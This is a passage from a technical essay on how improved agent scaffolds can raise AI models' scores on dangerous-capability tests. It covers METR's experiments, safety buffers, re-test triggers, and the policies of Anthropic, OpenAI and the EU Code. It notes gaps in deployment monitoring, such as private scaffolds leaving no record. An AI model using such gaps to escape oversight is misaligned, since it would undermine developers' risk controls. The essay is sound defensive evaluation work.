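| Worst case for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes | 1.5 times |

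The conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself therefore depends little on the scaffold. Even from the upper end of the interval, a better scaffold would have to more than triple the horizon to change that conclusion. The forecast depends much more on the scaffold. Codex and METR's scaffold differed by a factor of at least 2.7, so a better scaffold could plausibly extend the horizon 1.5 times, although METR had already put considerable work into its own.

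Part of that margin may already be gone. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required abilities its agent had not been given. Excluding them raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. The same proportional increase would raise the worst case to about 17 hours, and a further 16% gain from a better scaffold would raise it to 20. METR notes that the 28% increase is biased upwards, because it looked for broken tasks only among those its agent failed.

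Passing 20 hours would not prove that the model was dangerous. METR argues that agents usually do worse in real work than on its tasks, which gives its conclusion some margin for error. But METR did not measure that margin, so the reader can't tell how large a gain from a better scaffold it would cover.

METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, which METR did not verify independently. The assurance helps because a developer may know about scaffolds that an outside team could not find in two weeks. But OpenAI might not consider a 50% gain drastic, and a gain of that size could undermine the forecast. The assurance would be more useful if OpenAI stated the largest gain it had seen from any scaffold and how many scaffolds it had tried.

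METR could not simply repeat this argument for much stronger models. Since May 2026, it has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could no longer use them to confirm that a model's horizon was below 20 hours.

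## How large a safety buffer for future scaffolds should be

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months of further development as well as the model it had tested. A developer who makes an inability claim also has to account for future scaffolds, because people keep building them after a model's release. A claim that was true at release can be false a year later, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

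Let S_t be the set of scaffolds within the threat actor's reach t months after release. Old scaffolds usually remain available, so the set grows and the best score in it does not fall. The claim is still true in month t only if

max { f(m, s) : s ∈ S_t } < T

The developer knows f(m, s₀), the score measured before release, and has to estimate how much better scaffolds could add by month t. The safety buffer B is the allowance for that gain, and the developer should make the claim only if

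f(m, s₀) + B < T

If the buffer is too small, attackers may pass the threshold before anyone notices, but if it is too large, the developer adds costly safeguards to harmless models. On InterCode-CTF, better scaffolds raised GPT-4o's single-attempt score by 53 points. With a threshold of 50%, a 53-point buffer would put every model over the limit, even one that solved no tasks.

### What the buffer has to cover

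The buffer has to last until the developer can test the model again and act on the result. A developer who does this every six months needs a buffer large enough to cover six months of scaffold improvements.

How far scaffolds improve in that time depends on who works on them. METR considers later improvements by both the developer and malicious or reckless outsiders. Wei and colleagues found that even a lone attacker can improve a scaffold a good deal on a budget of less than $36. Attackers also benefit when companies improve coding agents for ordinary customers. The buffer therefore has to cover the best scaffold anyone makes available, plus whatever an attacker can add to it.

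If a model's weights are public or stolen, the buffer has to cover every scaffold people build for as long as the model is worth using. It also has to cover fine-tuned versions of the model. Eli and Joel, who wrote about this problem as part of risk-assessment work at SaferAI, argue that any assessment of open or stolen weights should account for later enhancements. They tried to estimate how quickly the gains from these enhancements accumulate, but concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

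Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) say in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a smaller buffer may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor what users send to the model and block risky enhancements. But this helps only if the developer recognises a dangerous scaffold from its traffic, and an attack scaffold may look much like a legitimate security tool.

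### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing models that was meant to avoid excessive caution. The protocol includes a safety buffer, and METR ran an experiment to roughly estimate the gains the buffer would have to cover.

METR assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering research questions. It had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

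The agents ran in four versions of METR's scaffold, which roughly retrace a year of its work:

- *Basic* has a short prompt and two tools, a command line and Python.
- *Chat* uses OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- *All tools* adds tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images. It also has better prompts and handles errors more reliably.
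- *All tools + RM* proposes eight actions at every step and carries out the one that a *reward model* rates highest. The reward model is a version of the agent's own model that METR fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | All tools + RM | 38% ± 6 |

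OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold, including the reward model, added only eight points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points. A developer who wants a cautious buffer should therefore start from 16 rather than eight.

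METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, although METR still expected substantial room for improvement. The InterCode-CTF result seems to contradict this because the original InterCode scaffold had serious faults, which left more room for improvement. METR's basic scaffold already worked better than two public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model, so METR's later versions had less to add.

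METR gives reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because it chose tasks that it expected to show differences between these agents. For some groups of tasks, it first ran an agent with a newer model and kept the group only if that agent solved something. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so a better prompt might have raised the 5%. A higher starting figure would shrink the 25-point gain but not the eight-point one.

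The estimates may be too low because few of the tasks involve dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had probably done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, so others could find easier improvements there. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, while someone with the weights could do more. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

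Another weakness of METR's comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is that METR had designed most of its improvements for GPT-4. More work on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap between the two models, in which case the gain from OpenAI's post-training would be larger than that gap.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Eight points may be a large gain on one test and a small one on another. To compare gains across tests, Davidson and colleagues use the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing power (compute) the developer would need for training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an enhancement then raises its score. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, then

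compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one of their examples, a model writes many solutions to a maths problem and a second model picks the best. Training the second model on human checks of every reasoning step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about eight points. Without this change, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one, 72% compared with 52%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the eight points are worth

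200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the enhancement was worth about eight times the training compute.

The same formula gives a much smaller figure for METR's eight points. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, and METR found that moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised scores by about 25 points. An eight-point gain on METR's tasks would then be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/25), or about two. This is very rough, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures and the two models may differ in other ways. But it illustrates how much the compute equivalent of a percentage point can vary between tests.

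Matching the gains from most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would take more than five times the training compute, and for some it would take more than 20 times. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, a gain equivalent to more than ten times the training compute. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much compute for each answer. These estimates come from other researchers' experiments, and the inventors of a method may have chosen tests that make it look good.

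A developer could use this unit by asking whether a model trained with, say, ten times the compute would still score below the threshold in the same scaffold. This isn't useful if more compute doesn't improve the score. The unit also fails when the task requires tools, because no amount of training compute lets a language model run commands on a server without a scaffold.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they found little data for this. On a set of questions that require several steps of research, the search scaffold scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same questions. If each 15 points is worth a tenfold increase in compute, the 39-point gain would be worth 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. They call this figure very uncertain because it is extrapolated from only two models.

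### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

Another approach is to forecast scores for both simple and highly developed scaffolds and use the gap between the forecasts to guide the buffer's size. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes such forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 equals the experts' level.

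For the low-elicitation case, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold on the first two sets. It had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages. For the high-elicitation case, they added the best results from public leaderboards. They then made each forecast in two steps. They first predicted the leading model's *Elo rating*, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then converted the rating into a score:

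Elo = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers fitted to past results, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1.

| Task set | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | 90% with low elicitation | 90% with high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

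Pimpale and colleagues forecast a RE-Bench score of 0.73 in January 2026, but made no high-elicitation forecast because nobody had published results with strong elicitation. The gap between their low- and high-elicitation forecasts is 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They think the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put much less work into Cybench scaffolds. A small gap between known scaffolds can therefore mean that nobody has yet tried hard to improve them.

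The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by January 2026, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, according to results collected by Guo and colleagues. That scaffold is about as simple as the one in the forecast, though the two may have had different limits. The larger OpenHands scaffold added less than one percentage point, leaving the model well below the high forecast of 87%, though another scaffold may have come closer.

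Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because the forecasts did not account for models that reason at length before answering. Such models may do on their own some of what elaborate scaffolds once added. The Cybench forecast is harder to check because Anthropic's later results compare different models and numbers of attempts rather than simple and elaborate scaffolds.

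The gap for Opus 4.5 was small, but at least one older model would have needed a much larger buffer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Suppose this test measured a dangerous skill and the threshold was 50%. A developer who added METR's eight-point buffer to the 33% score would have got 41% and concluded that the model was below the threshold, when in the best public scaffold it scored about 12 points above it. That scaffold used more computing power and instructions written for this kind of task, but an attacker could have used both.

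Forecasting error alone can also use up a buffer. Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on earlier results from six sets of questions, and its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. Some of these forecasts were for only about two months ahead, so the error over a year could be larger.

### Choosing a unit

A developer can state a buffer in any of these units:

| Unit | Example of a buffer | Where it breaks down |
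|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | The score must be at least eight points below the threshold | Near 0% and 100%, where the same number of points means something different |
| Task length | The model's time horizon must be at most a third of the dangerous level | Beyond the longest tasks in the test, or when a task is hard for reasons other than length |
| Training compute | A model with ten times the training compute must also stay below the threshold | When the task requires tools, or when more compute doesn't raise the score |
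| Months | The model must stay below the threshold even if better elicitation is worth a year of progress | When progress speeds up, or when new models improve in ways that a scaffold can't copy |

A buffer in percentage points is the easiest to use because most tests report percentages. But an eight-point gain means five times as many successes for a model that starts at 2% and only 16% more for one that starts at 50%. A model that starts at 95% can't gain eight points.

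A developer can reduce this problem by expressing the gain as a change in the odds. METR's rise from 30% to 38% multiplied the odds of success by about 1.43. The same change would take a model from 2% to 2.8%, or from 95% to 96.5%. A score of zero stays at zero however much the odds are multiplied, so the developer would have to start from the upper end of the interval instead. Using odds also doesn't make large gains predictable. The Incalmo action layer raised Claude Sonnet 4's result from 3 of 40 networks to 37, which multiplied the odds by about 150.

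Task length is a good measure of the buffer for claims about long autonomous projects. METR measured a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that was at least 2.7 times as long in METR's own scaffold as in Codex, so a threefold buffer would have covered that difference. But a developer can't check such a buffer for a model whose time horizon exceeds 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

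Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts imply that with strong elicitation, models will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified 22 months earlier, and on Cybench six months earlier. These figures estimate how much longer newer models would take to reach the same score with weaker elicitation. They don't measure how long it takes to build a better scaffold for a released model, which people might do within weeks.

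For most inability claims, I would state the buffer in points or odds on the dangerous tasks, because evaluators can measure both directly. A buffer stated in compute or months also depends on an assumption about how scores grow with training or time, and the error in that assumption can be larger than the buffer.

### Buffers in Anthropic's first policy and the EU Code

An early policy, Anthropic (2023), set stricter safeguards for a model that was already dangerous or would become so with further post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. These techniques included scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, but only the best ones Anthropic knew of at the time.

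Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. For such a model, the 1% limit would allow about $500,000 of extra work, far more than the data analyst's $1,000. Because the limit applies only to the attacker's spending, it doesn't cap how much the model improves. Wei and colleagues' improvements and the use of a downloaded scaffold such as Incalmo would both cost well under the limit.

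Anthropic's scoring rule provided a second allowance, which could also cover methods not yet known. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest would therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%. This rule is much stricter than an eight-point buffer below a 50% average, but it doesn't protect against a scaffold that makes a model succeed at tasks it had always failed.

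Under the EU Code, developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues specify that this margin must account for possible under-elicitation and capability improvements after the assessment. Developers must describe their margins to the AI Office and explain which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning. Samwald and colleagues do not set a size or unit for the margin.

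They also call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The margin must allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model.

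Measurement error alone can require a wide margin. Suppose the new model and the reference model get the same score but disagree on 26% of the tasks, as models did in Liu and Han's hardest coding tests. The new model's true score could still be about five points higher than the reference model's if the test has 400 tasks, or about 16 points higher if it has 40. To rule out any increase with reasonable confidence, the developer would need the new model to score about that many points below the reference model.

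Future scaffolds matter less in this comparison if they help both models equally, but Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often gain more from enhancements. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 36 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, though on different games. The margin also has to allow for the possibility that two models that score the same today may score differently in next year's scaffold.

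### Model X against METR's eight points

The developer of Model X now improves the reference scaffold until the gains stop, then tests the model on 400 tasks. The model still solves 42.5% of them, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 47%. The whole interval is below the 50% threshold, so the developer has good evidence that Model X lacks the capability with this scaffold today.

The reviewer then asks about scaffolds that people will build after the release. If the developer adds METR's eight points, the score becomes 50.5%, just above the threshold. Using odds instead gives about 51%, so the claim fails either way.

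However, METR's figure is a poor basis for this decision. Questions that mainly require knowledge or reasoning made up about 61% of the weight in its test, and hacking made up only about 2%. METR used models from 2023, which may respond to scaffolds differently than Model X does. It also started from a basic scaffold, whereas Model X's scaffold may already include many of the same improvements. Adding the eight points would then count them twice.

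The figure could also be much too small. It measures what one team achieved with the techniques it chose, while thousands of people with different ideas may work on a released model. Even in METR's experiment, the true gain could have been twice as large. For Model X, the claim would hold with a buffer of seven points but not eight, and METR's data aren't enough to choose between them.

The developer could get a more relevant figure from its own older models. Samwald and colleagues include the past accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties that a margin should reflect, and Eli and Joel recommend studying gains directly on dangerous-capability tests. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 25% on these tasks at its release a year ago and scores 37% in today's best scaffold. Scaffolds have added 12 points in a year, and the same gain would take Model X to 54.5%. If the previous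 model had gained only two points, Model X would be at 44.5%, and even the upper end of its interval would be just below the threshold.

One older model is a small sample, and a new kind of scaffold could bring a larger gain than any in the past. The developer should repeat the measurement with several older models and base the buffer on the largest gain, not the average. Until it has done so, it can claim that Model X is below the threshold with the scaffolds available at release, but it has no good evidence that the model will stay there for a year. If it publishes the weights, it will need evidence that the model will stay below the threshold for much longer than that.

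## Re-testing a released model when scaffolds improve

The developer of Model X could claim inability for only a few months and test the released model again before the claim expires. It could then use a smaller buffer, instead of looking for one that it can defend for a whole year.

Suppose scaffolds add r percentage points a month, a re-test takes t months and the response takes a months. If f is the latest score and T the threshold, the developer has to start the re-test within

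(T − f) / r − t − a months

The developer's older model gained 12 points in a year, or one point a month. If Model X scores 42.5% and the re-test and response take a month each, the developer can wait 5.5 months before starting the re-test. If the developer instead uses the upper end of the interval, about 47%, it can wait only one month.

Scaffolds don't improve this steadily. Incalmo turned most of Claude Sonnet 4's failures into successes in one step. If someone published a similar layer the day after a scheduled test, attackers could use it for months before the next test. So the developer has to watch for new scaffolds as well as test on a schedule.

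### From a new scaffold to a new rating

Public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers show which scaffolds are improving. The EU Code suggests that developers look for signs of misuse by monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. Samwald and colleagues also list user reports and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can examine how it is used. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments to catch mistakes and unsafe behaviour. The monitoring records could also show that a customer's scaffold had succeeded at something the model failed in tests. Private scaffolds that run on a copy of the weights leave no such record, so monitoring cannot replace the buffer entirely.

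The developer should define its triggers before release, because otherwise it can dismiss each new scaffold as unimportant. For Model X, it could promise a re-test whenever one of these things happens:

- A public scaffold raises a similar model's score on related tasks by three points or more.
- Someone publishes an action layer or specialist tool for the dangerous task.
- The developer gives its own product new tools, a better memory or more computing power per task.
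- A misuse report describes the model doing something it failed to do in tests.
- Three months have passed since the last test.

The three-point trigger equals the distance between the upper end of Model X's interval and the threshold. Chance alone will sometimes set it off, but false alarms are affordable. Running all 400 tasks would cost about $256, plus the staff time to connect the scaffold, if each run cost the $0.64 that Wang and Zhang paid for programming tasks. A developer can also test more often once a model reaches an early-warning level, such as the one Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

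For the re-test, the developer needs the same version of the model, the same tasks, and both the old scaffold and the new one. Running the old scaffold again shows whether the test itself has changed, as InterCode-CTF did when some of its websites stopped working. Suppose 40 of Model X's 400 tasks have broken, and a new scaffold raises its success rate on the other 360 from 42.5% to 52.5%. The model would solve 189 tasks, or 47% of the original 400, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the claim still held. Re-running the old scaffold would reveal the problem, because its score would have fallen from 42.5% to about 38%.

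Re-testing an old model has one advantage over testing a new one, because a model whose weights haven't changed cannot have memorised solutions published after its training. An agent with internet access could still look them up.

The developer should also decide in advance what it will do if the score reaches the threshold, because by then customers will depend on the model. It could add the safeguards it uses for more dangerous models, limit access to vetted customers, remove a tool, or withdraw the model. Under the EU Code, developers must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable or soon will be.

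Re-tests also need a rule for unclear results, such as an interval that includes the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The same rule would suit re-tests. None of these measures takes back what an attacker has already obtained, such as a working attack program.

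### What triggers a re-test under current policies

Anthropic used to assess its models after a set period of accumulated post-training enhancements. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this period was three months at first. Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, also triggered an assessment.

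*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that, in the 2024 wording, Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. A firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been stronger.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version no longer contains this trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applies alongside its governance framework. The table compares these documents with the EU Code.

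| Document | Regular review | Events that lead to a review | Role of scaffolds and other enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | After six months of accumulated enhancements | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Post-training enhancements were a trigger |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Every three to six months, all publicly deployed models | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Not named as a trigger |
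| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No fixed interval | New or changed deployments, including fine-tuning access, release of weights and significant new features | OpenAI monitors elicitation techniques and reassesses "as needed" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Further post-training, riskier uses in OpenAI's systems, serious incidents | Scaffolding named as a source of uncertainty, not as a trigger |
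| EU Code | Updated report every six months on the most capable models, with exceptions | New tools, more computing power during use, new integrations, incidents, better evaluation methods | Tools and further post-training are triggers; scaffolds not named |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a re-test when scaffolds improve. A much better public scaffold could count as an advance in evaluation methods, or as a development that makes the original assessment inaccurate. If so, the developer must update its report within a "reasonable" time. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. The Code doesn't specify whether a new scaffold in the developer's own product counts as a change to the model.

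OpenAI's version is looser in two ways. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI commits only to deciding every six months whether an update is needed. One of the Code's exceptions applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and *affordances* (what its tools and access allow it to do) are all unchanged. OpenAI's corresponding exception mentions only capabilities. If "capabilities" means what the weights can do, an outsider's scaffold never changes them, even if it greatly raises the model's score. OpenAI would still have to update the report if the scaffold materially undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

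In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to test with the best scaffolds available and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. That is a sound reason to test again, but the framework's "as needed" wording sets no deadline and no threshold of improvement that would require a new test. A scaffold built by an outsider is also not a new deployment by OpenAI, so it does not clearly fall under the framework's list of covered changes.

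These rules may change, as OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases during training. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Both reviews happen before release, so they do not by themselves lead to a re-test when a new scaffold appears afterward.

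Anthropic's calendar covers more models than the six-month rules do, but the company does not promise to repeat its tests in newer scaffolds for each Risk Report. It has to document its evaluations and their results, and it expects to analyse similar models together. A report could therefore cover an old model on time and still use that model's original scores.

The EU Code also provides for lighter tests between full assessments, with triggers such as elapsed time or a change in affordances. These tests don't have to meet the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer can learn from a high score that the claim no longer holds, but can't use a low score from a weak scaffold to show that it still does.

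Outsiders can do little to check whether developers re-test thoroughly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Under the EU Code, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an older one. These evaluators could try new scaffolds as they appear, without waiting for the developer to decide to re-test.

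### No published case of a changed rating

No developer appears to have reported that a better scaffold changed a released model's danger rating, or that a re-test prompted by a better scaffold confirmed the rating. In the nearest examples, which did not involve a developer's danger rating, better scaffolds raised released models' scores on InterCode-CTF and CORE-Bench, but native scaffolds made no significant difference in METR's February 2026 comparison. RAND's re-test of its hacking challenges is not an example, because RAND also changed the model.

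In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged significant under-elicitation but defended the company's ratings, arguing that the models were too far from the thresholds for better elicitation to matter much. That may well have been true, but Anthropic would have had to repeat the tests to confirm it.

Developers may have re-tested models without publishing the results, or they may have replaced the models before re-testing them. Either way, nobody outside the companies can say how often claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability fail after release. A developer that relies on re-testing should therefore publish the results even when the rating doesn't change, because a series of results would be evidence of how quickly better scaffolds reduce a model's safety margin.

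### Models that the developer cannot withdraw

If a re-test shows that the claim no longer holds for a model with public weights, the developer can warn potential victims, stop distributing copies and withhold the next model's weights, but people who already have the model can keep using it.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the evidence before release therefore has to cover a much longer period. Suppose again that scaffolds add one point a month. If the developer serves Model X through an interface, re-tests it every three months and needs two more months to test and respond, it has to allow for a gain of five points, so the model can score up to 45% before release. If it publishes the weights and people use the model for two years, it has to allow for 24 points, so the model can score no more than 26%. This calculation leaves out fine-tuning, which anyone who has the weights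 can also do. OpenAI therefore includes fine-tuning in its tests if it plans to release the weights, and it treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment.

A developer can gather some of this evidence by serving the model through an interface first. Samwald and colleagues list this kind of staged release as an example of a safeguard. If Model X's best score rises by only one point in a year of re-tests with new scaffolds, the developer has a better case for publishing the weights than at the start. If the score reaches 50%, the developer can still restrict access. The re-tests would not cover what people could achieve by fine-tuning the model unless the developer tested that too.

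A developer needs the same long-term evidence for private weights if it cannot protect them from the threat actor in its claim.

### Do old models still matter?

Re-testing old models may seem pointless because new ones appear so often. An attacker who can use a newer, more capable model has little reason to build a better scaffold for an old one. Each re-test also takes staff away from testing new models, which are more likely to be dangerous.

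However, the newest model may be harder to misuse. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in the new model, it adds safeguards, while the older model remains available without them because the developer judged that it lacked the capability. An attacker might do better with the old model in a new scaffold than with a stronger model that refuses to help or reports the request. Older models can also be cheaper to run, so an attacker can make more attempts, and an open model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy.

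Older models also get less attention under the six-month rules, because both the EU Code and OpenAI's governance framework apply them only to a developer's most capable models. Both also allow the developer to skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month. The Code's broader duty to update a report when its reasoning no longer holds still covers older models, but the developer first has to notice the problem.

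A developer can re-test some old models less often than others. It can begin with the most capable model that it released without special safeguards. If that model stays well below the threshold in the new scaffold, weaker models probably will too, but the developer should confirm this with a few runs because scaffolds can change which model scores higher. The developer can stop testing a model it has withdrawn if the weights have remained secure. It can also give an old model lower priority if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected public model, but it has to compare the two in the new scaffold to know that.
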